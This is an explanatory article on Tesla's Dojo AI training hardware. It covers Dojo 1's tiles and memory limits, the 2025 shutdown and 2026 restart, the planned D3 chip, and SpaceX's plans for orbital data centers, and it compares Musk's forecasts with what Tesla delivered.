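# Tesla's Dojo 3 training system and the plan to put it in space

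## What Dojo 3 is and who would build and launch it

Dojo 3 is the third generation of the computing hardware that Tesla, the American electric-car maker, designs in-house to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. In early November 2026 Tesla presented a roadmap of its coming chips, including D3, the processor for Dojo 3. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding* reported on 6 November that D3 was headed to space. Tesla gave no performance figure, memory size, manufacturing process or date for D3, according to *Tesla сообщила о планах по выпуску ИИ-ускорителей SI и Dojo 3* (2026), an article about the roadmap by the Russian trade site ServerNews.

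Under the plan, Tesla would design the chip, and SpaceX would supply the satellites to carry it and the rockets to launch them. Elon Musk runs both companies and sometimes presents their projects together, so it is easy to lose track of which company has promised what. Tesla showed the first Dojo chip in 2021, closed the project in August 2025 and restarted it in January 2026.

### Training and inference

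The models in Tesla's cars and robots are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose results depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called *parameters*. *Training* sets those numbers. A computer runs examples, such as clips of driving video, through the network, compares the output with the desired output, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this many thousands of times with new examples. *Inference* is the use of the finished model. In a car, the model turns camera images into steering and braking commands, and its parameters stay the same.

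Training and inference put different demands on a chip. A common training method uses about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its latest correction and 12 for a more precise copy and two running averages that steady the learning. Inference at the same precision needs only the 2 bytes for the parameter. A model with a billion parameters therefore takes about 16 gigabytes (GB) to train and 2 GB to run, not counting intermediate results, which also take up more memory in training. A large training job runs on thousands of processors that must keep exchanging corrections, so a slow connection holds up the whole job. The chip in a car works alone and has to answer within a fraction of a second while drawing little power.

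Tesla treats the two as separate lines of work. The training section of Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), its first-quarter report to shareholders, covers two clusters of processors in Texas, Cortex 1 and Cortex 2. Tesla rates them at more than 100,000 and more than 130,000 "H100 equivalents", named after the Nvidia processor the industry uses as a benchmark, though the second figure includes capacity still to come. One sentence in that section covers Dojo 3, which Tesla is developing "in an effort to reduce the cost of training over time". The sentence doesn't mention space, and a chip could serve that purpose just as well on the ground.

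In practice, the division between inference and training chips is looser. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4's Raw* (2026) reported that Musk said on 22 November that SI5, the next inference chip, would go first to Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots and its training clusters. Tesla plans volume production of SI5 for April 2027. If the chip performs well in the clusters, Tesla will have less need for a separate training chip on Earth, and the case for D3 will depend more on what it can do in orbit.

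### Memory, chiplets and packaging

The only technical change Tesla has disclosed for D3 is to its memory. The earlier Dojo design relied on SRAM, but D3 is to have several chiplets and stacked HBM, Tom's Hardware reported.

*SRAM* (static random-access memory) sits on the processor die, a piece of silicon cut from a wafer. It is very fast, but each bit usually takes six transistors, so even a little memory takes up a lot of silicon. *HBM* (high-bandwidth memory) is slower but holds far more. It stores each bit with one transistor and one capacitor, and its makers stack several memory dies and place the stack next to the processor in the same package.

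The first Dojo had little SRAM. Its building block, the *training tile*, joined 25 D1 chips in one wafer-sized package. According to ServerNews, the 25 chips had 11 GB of SRAM in total, or about 0.44 GB each. The billion-parameter model from the example above needs 16 GB, so it would not fit in the SRAM of an entire tile, but it would fit in a single modern HBM stack, which holds tens of gigabytes.

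A *chiplet* is a small die that works with others in one package as a single larger chip. Using small dies lowers manufacturing costs because a speck of dust that ruins one wastes less silicon. It also lets a designer combine dies from different factories or processes. The way the dies are arranged and connected is called *packaging*. In *2.5D* packaging, they lie side by side on a shared base with very dense wiring. In *3D* packaging, they are stacked, which shortens the wires further but traps heat, because heat from the lower dies must pass through the upper ones. According to ServerNews, D3 combines both. This brings it closer to Nvidia's training processors, which also pair large dies with HBM, than to Tesla's own D1.

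It also sets D3 apart from the rest of Tesla's roadmap. The chip in today's cars has a conventional package and probably 16 GB of ordinary graphics memory, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉SI系列芯片蓝图流出* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the Tom's Hardware article. The next two inference chips put several dies into one module, but HBM is unlikely even in the later one, partly because of its cost, according to the article.

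### Who does what

Tesla designs its chips and pays others to make them. TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea will each make their own version of SI5, and Samsung has a contract that runs to 2033 for SI6, the next generation, ServerNews reports. These arrangements are for inference chips. Tesla has not disclosed a manufacturing process for D3, so outsiders can't tell which factory would make it or whether that factory exists yet.

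SpaceX's part grew in February 2026, when it took over xAI, Musk's AI company and the developer of the chatbot Grok. AFP's *Musk merges xAI into SpaceX in bid to build space data centers* (2026) reported that the aim was to put data centers in space, and that Musk said SpaceX would launch a constellation of solar-powered satellites to do so. SpaceX now has rockets, satellites and, through xAI, a need for large amounts of computing. Tesla has no rockets or satellites, but in January it announced a $2 billion investment in xAI and an agreement on how the two would work together, according to Carlson and Grush (2026), in *Musk says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI chip project to kick off in Texas*.

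That article is mainly about Terafab, the chip factory that Musk announced in March 2026 as a joint project of Tesla and SpaceX. He wants it to make one chip for inference in cars, robotaxis and robots, and a high-power chip designed for space, the role the November roadmap gives D3. Carlson and Grush report that Musk expected xAI to use the vast majority of the chips and gave no timeline for the factory or its output. If he is right, a chip designed by Tesla would mostly serve xAI, a subsidiary of SpaceX.

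The large Terafab plant will be built in Grimes County, northwest of Houston, according to Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026). The location has caused some confusion because Musk spoke of Austin in March, and Tesla is putting a smaller research factory of its own on its Austin campus.

Tesla and SpaceX may merge. Each has set up a committee to examine closer ties, but EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Committees Review Merger Without Announced Terms* (2026) found no agreed terms in either company's filings. Formal merger talks began in October and had produced no agreement by the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX, Tesla Weigh Potential All-Stock Merger* (2026). Until the companies reach one, Tesla's roadmap does not commit SpaceX to launch anything, nor do SpaceX's satellite plans commit Tesla to deliver a chip.

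### What an orbital data center is

An *orbital data center* is a satellite, or a group of them, that carries AI processors. Solar panels supply the electricity, and in some orbits they stay in sunlight almost all the time. The processors turn nearly all of that electricity into heat. On the ground, air or water would carry this heat away, but a satellite in a vacuum must move the heat from the chips to a *radiator*, a panel that gives it off as infrared light. Laser links pass data between satellites, which matters most for training, where the processors have to keep exchanging their corrections. More processors need more solar panel and radiator area, which adds to the mass that a rocket has to lift.

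SpaceX showed its first design for an orbital data center, the AI1 satellite, in June 2026. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) describes it as a solar-powered craft for low Earth orbit that radiates its heat into space. James (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft* that the onboard computing hardware would draw 120 kilowatts, with peaks of 150, and that the craft would have a wider span than a Boeing 747. One rack of Nvidia's 2025 servers draws roughly 120 kilowatts. James also reports that the chip payload is interchangeable, so SpaceX could fly AI1 with other processors before D3 is ready. D3 would still need a satellite of this kind to reach orbit.

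Musk measures these plans in *gigawatts per year*, the total electrical power of the computing hardware he wants to add each year. One gigawatt is a million kilowatts, or about 8,300 AI1 satellites at 120 kilowatts each.

### Why the chips changed their names

Until the autumn of 2026, the names of Tesla's inference chips began with AI. President Donald Trump then directed federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Sunil's *Musk to rename SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI after Trump's 'super intelligence' push* (2026). Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) reports that Musk posted on 4 October that SpaceX's AI unit, by then called SpaceXAI, would become SpaceXSI. A month later, Tesla's roadmap had SI in place of AI throughout, including in the name of the chip already in cars on the road.

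"Superintelligence" usually means a machine far more capable than any human, but it doesn't have that meaning in these names. A buyer can't learn anything about the hardware from the new label.

| Name since November 2026 | Earlier names | Use | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI4 | HW4, AI4 | Tesla's current cars | Samsung |
| SI5 | HW5, AI5 | First Optimus robots and training clusters | TSMC and Samsung |
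| SI6 | AI6 | Inference, the generation after SI5 | Samsung |
| D3 | No change | Training, in the Dojo 3 system | Not disclosed |

The old names remain common. EconoTimes still used AI4 and AI5 in December, as did The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles*, which reported that Musk had dropped AI4.5, an intermediate chip that Tesla had planned to use next in its cars. SpaceX's AI1 is a satellite and not part of this series.

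### What kinds of evidence there are

Nobody outside Tesla can test a D3 chip yet, so any judgment of the plan has to rely on other evidence, some of which is much more reliable than the rest.

Tesla's record with the first two Dojo generations is the firmest evidence because it has already happened, although those were different designs. Musk's public statements are the best guide to his intentions, but they are unreliable on timing. Carlson and Grush mention his history of over-promising on goals and timelines. His figures also need careful reading. EconoTimes reports that he has put SI5 at about 10 times the raw computing power of SI4 and up to 50 times its overall performance. Both can be true because the larger figure assumes that Tesla engineers the chip and its software together.

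Slides take more preparation than remarks, but no regulator checks them. 凤凰网 points out that the roadmap appears to give the wrong manufacturing process for SI4, a chip Tesla has been putting in cars for years. Filings with regulators carry more weight because a company can face penalties for false statements in them. That mainly helps with present facts, since a filing that describes a plan shows only that the company had the plan.

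Physical calculations can show what a satellite would need even where SpaceX has published little, because a radiator of a given size and temperature gives off a given amount of heat. The results are reliable as long as the assumed temperatures and efficiencies are sound. Hardware tests are just as reliable for the parts tested, but they involve other processors and apply to D3 only to the extent that its design is similar. Estimates of cost and schedule are the least certain, because they multiply one uncertain number by another. The largest of these numbers, the future price of a launch, depends on a rocket program that SpaceX has yet to finish.

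## What Dojo 1 and Dojo 2 delivered, 2019 to 2025

Musk first mentioned Dojo on 22 April 2019, at an event about Tesla's self-driving technology, and described it as a supercomputer for training AI. *Tesla's Dojo, a timeline* (Bellan, 2025), from the news site TechCrunch, lists what Musk and Tesla promised over the next six years. In August 2020 Musk said the first version was "about a year away".

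A year later, Tesla had one working training tile. It showed the tile and the D1 chip on 19 August 2021 at AI Day, a recruiting event for engineers. Ganesh Venkataramanan, who led the project, said this first working tile had arrived the week before. His team had run a small language model on it, on a laboratory bench with limited cooling, according to TweakTown's transcript of his talk. He promised a computer with four times the performance of existing systems at the same cost, 1.3 times the performance per watt and one-fifth of the footprint. He said Tesla was planning a next generation with a further tenfold gain.

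Tesla's engineers described the design in much more detail in August 2022 at Hot Chips, a chip industry conference. By the second AI Day, on 30 September 2022, they had built a full cabinet and used Dojo to generate a picture of a Tesla pickup truck on Mars. Tesla next planned to join ten cabinets into a cluster it called an ExaPOD. It said it was on schedule to finish the first in the first quarter of 2023 and planned seven in Palo Alto, California, as Electrek (2022) reported.

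### From chip to cluster

The smallest unit of Dojo 1 is a processor core that Tesla calls a training node. The engineers based its size on the distance a signal can travel in one tick of a clock running at just over 2 gigahertz. It contains wiring, arithmetic units, 1.25 megabytes (MB) of SRAM and a small programmable processor that controls the rest. Each core connects directly to its neighbors, including those on the next chip or the next tile, so the whole machine forms one flat grid.

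A D1 chip has 354 of these cores. TSMC made it on a 7-nanometer process, with 50 billion transistors on a die of 645 square millimeters. *The Microarchitecture of DOJO, Tesla's Exa-Scale Computer* (Talpes, Sarma and colleagues, 2023) gives the chip's speed as 362 teraflops, or 362 trillion arithmetic operations a second. The transcript of the 2021 talk has 333, which is probably a slip, because 25 chips at 333 teraflops would give a tile 8.3 petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second), and Venkataramanan said 9.

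The memory of a tile follows from the memory of a core:

- 354 cores × 1.25 MB = 442.5 MB per chip
- 25 chips × 442.5 MB = 11,062.5 MB, or about 11 GB per tile

Tesla rounded these to 440 MB and 11 GB on its Hot Chips slides, which ServeTheHome's *Tesla Dojo AI Tile Microarchitecture* reproduced.

To make a tile, TSMC places 25 D1 dies on a wafer-sized base that carries the wiring between them. The dies are tested first so that one bad die doesn't ruin the other 24. Power comes in from below and heat leaves through the top, which keeps all four edges free for data connections. Each die draws about 400 watts, so 25 of them draw about 10 kilowatts. The whole tile draws 15 kilowatts, with the other 5 going to power conversion, data connections and wiring, according to *Tesla Dojo*, an early account of the design by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

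| Level | Built from | Cores | Petaflops (16-bit) | SRAM | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 chip | 354 cores | 354 | 0.36 | 0.44 GB | 0.4 kW |
| Training tile | 25 chips | 8,850 | 9 | 11 GB | 15 kW |
| Tray | 6 tiles | 53,100 | 54 | 66 GB | 100 kW |
| Cabinet | 2 trays | 106,200 | 108 | 132 GB | about 200 kW |
| ExaPOD | 10 cabinets | 1,062,000 | about 1,100 | 1.3 TB | about 2,000 kW |

The tray's power and speed are Tesla's figures from the second AI Day, as recorded in *Tesla AI Day 2022* (McLellan, 2022). The power figures for a cabinet and an ExaPOD are the tray's multiplied by 2 and by 20. The ExaPOD figure is consistent with an accident Tesla described at the same event, in which engineers testing the power and cooling equipment pushed the load past 2 megawatts and tripped the local substation. One of SpaceX's 120-kilowatt AI1 satellites could run a single Dojo 1 tray, and an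 ExaPOD would need about 17 satellites.

Tesla designed all this around communication between chips. In an ordinary cluster, data moves quickly within a processor but much more slowly between processors, so adding more of them brings diminishing gains. A D1 can move 8 terabytes (TB) a second across its edges, which Venkataramanan said was more than twice the rate of the best network switch chips of 2021. In principle, software could then spread one neural network over hundreds of chips as if they were one large chip.

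Tesla said in 2022 that one tile matched six boxes of GPUs, the graphics processors that Nvidia sells for AI, and cost less than one box. If each box held eight Nvidia A100s, the usual number, the six boxes would have a combined rated speed of about 15 petaflops, compared with the tile's 9. The claim can therefore be true only if GPUs leave much of their capacity unused when training Tesla's networks. That is plausible for the image networks Tesla was training at the time, but Tesla made the comparison itself, using its own software.

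### The memory problem

In February 2020 Musk promised that Dojo would have "plenty of memory", but the D1 chip had no direct connection to external memory. Competing processors carry less SRAM but have a fast link to HBM or similar memory, Byrne explained for the research firm TechInsights in *Tesla Dojo Opens for AI Training*. Data for a D1 had to enter at the edge of the grid and pass from chip to chip. Byrne reported that at first Tesla couldn't move it fast enough to keep the D1s busy.

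Within a week of the first AI Day, SemiAnalysis had warned in *The Tesla Dojo Chip Is Impressive* that a full ExaPOD would have only 1.33 TB of SRAM, far too little for models with trillions of parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training requirement described earlier, 1.33 TB has room for about 83 billion parameters and nothing else. A model with a trillion parameters would need 16 TB, the SRAM of 12 ExaPODs.

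Tesla dealt with this by adding memory at the edges. It put another chip of its own design on a card, the Dojo Interface Processor, which plugs into an ordinary server and connects to the tiles. Each card has 32 GB of HBM, and 20 cards sit under each six-tile tray, according to xpu.pub's *Tesla Dojo Details Disclosed in 2022 Foreshadow Cautious Comments*. That makes 640 GB per tray and 12.8 TB for the 20 trays of an ExaPOD, which rounds to the 13 TB Tesla announced.

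The cards gave Dojo about ten times as much memory as it had in SRAM, but it was farther from the processors. Five cards together could send up to 4.5 TB a second to the tiles, according to ServeTheHome's *Tesla Dojo Custom AI Supercomputer at HC34*, an account of Tesla's second Hot Chips talk. Twenty cards could therefore send at most 18 TB a second to six tiles capable of 54 petaflops. To keep the tiles fully occupied, they would have to use each byte in about 3,000 operations.

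xpu.pub called the arrangement "downright odd" and saw in it a possible lack of forethought. The second part may be a little unfair. Venkataramanan's 2021 talk already included interface processors with shared memory, so Tesla had expected to need some. It seems to have misjudged how much data the chips would need, and how quickly.

How much this mattered depended on the network. Most image networks of the time were *convolutional*, meaning that they slid small filters across a picture and reused each number in a filter at every position. Once the filters were in SRAM, the arithmetic units could stay busy with them for a long time. A large language model has far more parameters, too many to fit in SRAM, and uses each one in far fewer calculations per word, so the processor spends more of its time waiting for parameters to arrive.

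For this reason, Patel and Kostovic (2023), in *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion*, judged Dojo a great fit for Tesla's own use but not useful for large language models. They also noted that convolutional networks make very poor use of GPUs, which partly supports Tesla's comparison. Tesla said at Hot Chips that most of its work ran entirely in SRAM. The first tile did run a language model, but it was only minGPT, a small version of GPT made for teaching.

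Before a network can train on driving clips, ordinary servers have to read and decode the video. Tesla's engineers showed that one server could load data fast enough for two of their internal models but not for a third, so they designed the system so that they could add data-loading servers without adding tiles.

Tesla also needed a way to divide a network among a million cores. Venkataramanan said Tesla's compiler, which translates a model into instructions for the hardware, would do this without any handwritten low-level code. SemiAnalysis reported that when the audience asked about the software afterwards, Tesla's staff said they had not solved the problem. SemiAnalysis expected that researchers would do part of the work by hand and adapt their models to the small memory.

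Tesla's models also grew. In July 2024 Musk said the next driving model would have roughly five times as many parameters. Such growth reduces the advantage of a machine whose fast memory is fixed when the chip is made, and D3's planned HBM directly addresses this problem.

### Promises and outcomes

In August 2021, SemiAnalysis advised readers to assume that Dojo would arrive later than Tesla said, citing Tesla's record with its cars and driving software. Patel and Kostovic reported in June 2023 that Tesla had meant to increase production several times in 2022 but failed each time because of faults in the chip and the system around it.

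| Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|
| August 2020: first version in about a year | One tile ran on a bench in August 2021. Production began in July 2023. |
| August 2021: full system in 2022 | Tesla had built its first cabinet by the end of September 2022. |
| August 2022: Tesla will need fewer additional GPUs in 2023 | In July 2023 Musk said Tesla would take Nvidia hardware as fast as Nvidia could deliver it. |
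| September 2022: first ExaPOD by March 2023, seven in Palo Alto | Bellan lists no finished ExaPOD. |
| June 2023: 100 exaflops by October 2024 | In July 2024 Musk expected Dojo 1 to reach about 8,000 H100 equivalents by the end of the year. |
| July 2023: more than $1 billion for Dojo through 2024 | Tesla's capital spending on all AI had reached about $5 billion by January 2025. Bellan gives no separate total for Dojo. |
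| January 2024: $500 million for a Dojo in Buffalo, New York | Bellan lists no opening. |
| July 2025: Dojo 2 at scale in 2026, with about 100,000 H100 equivalents | Tesla closed the project in August 2025. |

Tesla had some basis for the ExaPOD date when it gave it. The company was assembling one tile a day in September 2022, and an ExaPOD needs 120, so the tiles for the first could have been ready by the end of January 2023. At that rate, the tiles for all seven would have taken 840 days. Tesla was still bringing its hardware together in late 2023. Ludlow and Gurman (2023), in *Tesla's push into supercomputers, potentially worth $500 billion in added market value*, reported that it had just installed Dojo equipment at a central site in Palo Alto after using several data centers.

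The target of 100 exaflops, or 100,000 petaflops, is harder to judge because sources disagree about what it covered. xpu.pub took it to mean Dojo alone. *Elon Musk says Tesla will spend $1 billion* (Hetzner, 2023) described it as Tesla's total in-house computing capacity, which could include Nvidia processors. Reaching it with Dojo alone would have required about 276,000 D1 chips, or 92 ExaPODs.

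Tesla appears to have ordered far fewer chips than that. TechPowerUp, citing Taiwan's Economic Daily, reported that TSMC had 10,000 D1 chips in its production queue for the next year, after Tesla had doubled its order. Ten thousand chips provide 3.6 exaflops, equal to a little over three ExaPODs. The figure came from unnamed insiders, but a 100-exaflop Dojo would need more than 25 times as many chips.

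Musk's own forecast of 8,000 H100 equivalents also falls well short of the 100-exaflop target. Byrne equated 100 exaflops with more than 25,000 H100s, which would make 8,000 less than a third of the target. His conversion seems to use Nvidia's rating for 8-bit arithmetic. At the H100's 16-bit speed of about one petaflop, 8,000 H100s would provide about 8 exaflops, roughly as much as the seven ExaPODs that Tesla had planned for Palo Alto two years earlier.

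Nvidia's processors did most of Tesla's training throughout. In September 2022 Tesla was using 10,000 GPUs for training and another 4,000 to label video automatically. By the middle of 2023 it had about 16,000 A100s and 4,000 older V100s, according to Patel and Kostovic. It then built Cortex, a cluster in Texas that had roughly 50,000 H100s by January 2025. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), filed with its second-quarter results that July, put Cortex at 67,000 H100 equivalents. Its section on AI hardware doesn't mention Dojo. Tesla had forecast a total of about 90,000 H100 equivalents for the end of 2024. Even if Dojo 1 reached Musk's figure of 8,000, it would have supplied only about 9 percent of that total.

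When Tesla announced the $500 million for Buffalo, Musk said that the sum would buy only a 10,000-processor H100 system and that Tesla would spend more than that on Nvidia hardware the same year. In June 2024 he estimated that year's Nvidia purchases at $3 billion to $4 billion.

Elon Musk was fairly open that Dojo was a hedge. "Frankly if they could deliver us enough GPUs, we might not need Dojo," he told analysts in July 2023, as Hetzner reported. In January 2024 he called it a long shot worth taking because the payoff could be so large. That July, with Nvidia's processors scarce, he said that Tesla would have to put much more effort into Dojo and that he saw a path to competing with Nvidia. The investment bank Morgan Stanley had expected more of Dojo, estimating in 2023 that it could add $500 billion to Tesla's market value.

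Tesla's descriptions of hardware it had already built have been much more accurate than its forecasts. The D1's core count, memory and speed are essentially the same in the 2021 talk, the 2022 slides and the 2023 paper, and TSMC made the chip. Tesla was wrong about when it would have a working cluster and how large the cluster would be. It has yet to show a D3 chip, so everything it has said about that chip is a forecast.

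### Dojo 2 and the closure

*Tesla shuts down Dojo, the AI training supercomputer* (Bellan, 2025) reports that Tesla meant the second-generation chip, D2, to relieve the D1's bottlenecks in moving data. At its second AI Day, Tesla promised that D2 and a new tile would bring another tenfold gain in performance. In April 2024 TSMC said that Dojo's next-generation tile was in production. Bellan identifies this as the D2 tile, which puts the whole tile on a single wafer instead of using 25 separate chips. Tesla still had no large system built from these tiles 15 months later, when Musk told investors on 23 July 2025 that Dojo 2 would be operating at scale sometime in 2026.

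On the same call he said it seemed intuitive to make Dojo 3 and SI6, then called AI6, "basically the same chip". Five days later Tesla signed its $16.5 billion SI6 contract with Samsung.

On 7 August, 15 days after the call, Bloomberg reported that Musk had ordered Dojo shut down and that Peter Bannon, who had led it since Venkataramanan left in November 2023, was leaving Tesla. About 20 team members had recently gone to DensityAI, a new company, and Tesla was moving the rest to other computing projects, according to Bloomberg News' *Tesla Disbands Dojo Team in Blow to AI Autonomous Effort* (2025). Tesla would rely more on Nvidia and AMD for computing power.

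DensityAI was working on chips, hardware and software for data centers that serve robots, cars and AI agents, which is close to what Dojo was for. Venkataramanan founded it with two other former Tesla employees, Bill Chang and Ben Floering. Chang was the engineer who had told the story of the tripped substation, and Floering had co-written the 2023 paper on the D1.

Within a day, Musk explained on X that "it doesn't make sense for Tesla to divide its resources" between two quite different chips. He wrote that AI5, AI6 and their successors would be "excellent for inference and at least pretty good for training". On 10 August he added that once all paths had converged on AI6, he had to close Dojo and make "some tough personnel choices", because Dojo 2 was "an evolutionary dead end". He wrote that Dojo 3 "arguably lives on" as a large number of AI6 chips on a single board. According to TeslaOracle's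 *Tesla's AI5 & AI6 to be the best AI chips by far*, he called the choice obvious in retrospect a few weeks later, since "all our silicon talent is focused on making 1 incredible chip".

Electrek's *Elon Musk confirms he killed Tesla Dojo, but his reason raises eyebrows* (2025) rejected this account as a cover story. It argued that the loss of key engineers had crippled the project and that Musk presented a near-mutiny as a technical decision. Bannon was in charge of all of Tesla's chips, including AI6, so Electrek thought it would have been strange to dismiss him for delivering such a good one. It also doubted that a single chip was the best solution for both training and inference, because training generally needs higher numerical precision. Only weeks earlier, Electrek added, Musk had been saying that "Dojo 2 is good, but Dojo 3 will be great."

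The first argument is weaker than it looks because, as Electrek acknowledged, nobody outside Tesla knew whether Bannon had resigned or Musk had pushed him out. The second has some merit, but Musk claimed only that the new chips would be "pretty good" at training. A single chip line also made economic sense. SemiAnalysis noted in 2021 that Tesla was committing to only 3,000 D1 chips, far too few to spread the cost of designing them. Using the same chip in cars and robots spreads that cost over more units.

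The timing counts against Musk's version. He mentioned a common chip before the closure became public, so he didn't invent the idea afterwards. But he applied it to Dojo 3, and on the same call he was still promising a large Dojo 2 for the following year. The news of the departures was the only development between that call and the closure that bore directly on Dojo 2. Most likely, Tesla already had doubts about a separate training chip and losing the engineers settled the matter.

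Tesla restarted Dojo 3 in January 2026, five months after deciding to shut the project down, and Musk was soon inviting engineers to apply for jobs on it (Jacobs, 2026, *Tesla restarts Dojo AI project after shutdown, pivots to "space-based AI compute"*). By then, the two men who had led Dojo 1 and Dojo 2 had left, along with about 20 of the engineers who had learned from the mistakes made on the D1.

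## What Musk said about Dojo 3 before November 2026

Musk announced the restart in two posts on X on 18 January 2026. In the first, he wrote that Tesla would restart work on Dojo 3 now that "the AI5 chip design is in good shape". He asked engineers who wanted to work on "the highest volume chips in the world" to send Tesla three bullet points on the toughest technical problems they had solved.

In the second post, Musk said what each chip was for, using the old names. SI4 would make cars far safer than human drivers, SI5 would make them "almost perfect" and improve Optimus, and SI6 would be for Optimus and data centers. The electric-vehicle site EVXL quoted the last line as "AI7/Dojo3 will be for space-based AI compute" in *Tesla Revives Dojo3 for Space* (2026). The copy in ForkLog's *Tesla Revives Dojo Project for Space-Based AI Computing* (2026) omits the word "for". ForkLog's own text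 says the chip "will be designed for" computing in space, which is probably the result of translation into Russian and back, since the site also publishes in Russian. This is a stronger claim than the other two, because a chip can go to space without having been designed for it.

EVXL tied the timing of the restart to Nvidia, which had unveiled competing driving models two weeks earlier. But it also called the restart "a SpaceX play disguised as a Tesla announcement" and said Dojo 3's new purpose suited SpaceX's plan to go public. The link to SpaceX was real, because SpaceX applied by the end of the month for permission to launch up to a million data-center satellites. EVXL also concluded that Dojo 3 would no longer train driving models on Earth. Musk hadn't written that, and in April Tesla said the chip was meant to make training cheaper.

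On 28 January, ten days after the posts, Musk told investors on Tesla's earnings call that the company would have to build "a Tesla TeraFab" to avoid a chip shortage in three or four years, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says Tesla Needs to Build Its Own Factory to Make Chips* (2026). He also said that Tesla needed its chips for its own cars, robots and data centers and was unlikely to sell any to others, according to a summary of the call by the software company VectorShift (2026). That is hard to reconcile with making a chip for satellites that another company would own. By March he was presenting the factory as a joint project with SpaceX.

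### Gigawatts per year

After SpaceX's application, Musk answered questions about how the satellites would handle training. He wrote that "most of training is inference for the purpose of training", so chips built for inference could do most of the work (Tesla North, *Tesla’s Next AI Chips Are Being Built for Space, Musk Says*, 1 February).

This is true of some kinds of training. In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Making the attempts is inference, and it can take up most of the computing time. Satellites could run the attempts separately and exchange only the results. In the earlier stage, when a model learns from a fixed collection of text or video, the processors have to keep exchanging corrections. Whether Musk's "most" is accurate depends on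 the model and the stage of training, and he gave no figures for either.

Musk then said that SI5 and SI6 would be "fine for space at the low GW/year scale", and that SpaceX would need later chips to launch larger volumes. The satellite counts below assume 120 kilowatts of computing hardware per satellite, as in SpaceX's AI1 design.

| Chips | Musk's scale for orbit | AI1 satellites needed each year |
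|---|---|---|
| SI5 and SI6 | Low gigawatts per year | About 8,300 per gigawatt |
| AI7/Dojo 3 | More than 10 gigawatts per year | More than 83,000 |
| AI8/Dojo 4 | More than 100 gigawatts per year | More than 830,000 |

These numbers measure how much hardware SpaceX would launch, not how fast a chip is. Any of the chips could run in a single satellite. Weight is probably the reason to change chips as the numbers grow. A heavier radiator is tolerable on a few hundred satellites, but on 83,000 it would be worth designing a chip that needs less cooling. Musk didn't give this reason in February, but his description in March fits it.

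The scale also indicates that SpaceX would have to buy most of the chips, because Tesla has announced no use for so much computing. In July Tesla put its two Cortex training clusters at a little over 205 megawatts together. Musk was talking about adding ten gigawatts every year, nearly 50 times as much.

### The description of D3 in March

Musk gave his fullest account of the chip on 21 March 2026, when he presented the Terafab project at the disused Seaholm Power Plant in Austin. The factory would make two kinds of chip, one of which he described as "a high power chip that is designed for space". Electrek's *Tesla and SpaceX announce $25B ‘Terafab’ chip factory* and SpaceNews' *SpaceX offers details on orbital data center satellites* both call this chip D3.

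He gave no wattage for "high power". For comparison, each D1 in the first Dojo drew about 400 watts.

Musk wanted the chip to run "a little hotter" than it would on Earth. A hotter surface gives off more heat per square meter, so a hotter chip needs only a smaller and lighter radiator. But heat also makes transistors waste more power and wear out sooner, which limits how hot Tesla can run the chip.

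The third requirement was to survive the conditions in orbit. Musk's list, as S&P Global's *Tesla and SpaceX to build advanced chip facility Terafab in Austin* (2026) reported it, had high-energy ions, photons and a buildup of electrons. They do different kinds of harm:

- An ion that passes through a memory cell can flip the bit stored there. Engineers call this a *soft error*, because the cell still works afterwards.
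- Energetic photons, such as X-rays, slowly degrade transistors over the life of the satellite.
- Electrons collect on and inside the craft until they discharge as a spark, which can destroy a component.

Accounts differ on how Tesla would deal with radiation. SpaceNews mentions "radiation protection", which suggests shielding or tougher transistors. According to steve.blog's *TERAFAB Launch on the Moon* (2026), a personal blog post written the day after the event, the chip would "be robust to a higher soft error rate". Tesla would then let more errors happen and rely on the chip and its software to correct or absorb them. This adds less weight than shielding and suits neural networks, where a small error in one number out of billions often doesn't affect the result. The chip would still need other protection against slow damage and sparks.

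Musk described what such a chip should be like rather than a design Tesla had finished. He gave no speed, memory size or date for it.

Musk said that most of the computing power would go to space. He guessed that the much larger output he eventually hopes for would include 100 to 200 gigawatts of chips a year for use on the ground and about a terawatt, or 1,000 gigawatts, for orbit. That would put 83 to 91 percent in space, slightly more than the 80 percent in Electrek's report. SpaceNews quotes him as saying that the "vast majority" of production at the first, smaller Austin factory would go to D3. It also reports that he said a terawatt was 50 times the combined yearly output of all makers of advanced chips. By that estimate, the industry now produces about 20 gigawatts a year, so the lower limit he had set for Dojo 3 in February was half the industry's output.

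Reports from March disagree on whose chip D3 is. S&P Global calls the space processor SpaceX's chip, while steve.blog credits it to SpaceX, Tesla and xAI together. The name suggests it is Tesla's, since Tesla's earlier Dojo chips were D1 and D2. Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had also announced a Dojo 3 for space in January. S&P Global's description makes sense if it means that SpaceX is the customer.

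### The start of design talks in April

Musk next mentioned Dojo 3 in an X post about AI5, apparently on 15 April. He congratulated Tesla's chip designers on the tape-out and added that "AI6, Dojo 3 and other exciting chips" were in the works, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk demonstrates first sample of Tesla AI5 processor*. Tom's Hardware took this to mean that Tesla had not given up on the wafer-sized processors of the earlier Dojo. But Musk had only named Dojo 3, and the chiplets in the November roadmap point to a different construction.

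A week later, on the first-quarter earnings call, he was more specific about how far the work had come. He said there was "a lot of momentum" in the design of SI6, and then, "we've begun to discuss ideas for Dojo 3". Tesla's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), the primary record of this remark, is dated 31 March, the end of the quarter. The call took place on 22 April, the date of Axios' *Tesla's earnings rise, but AI expenses are adding up* (2026), which includes comments from it.

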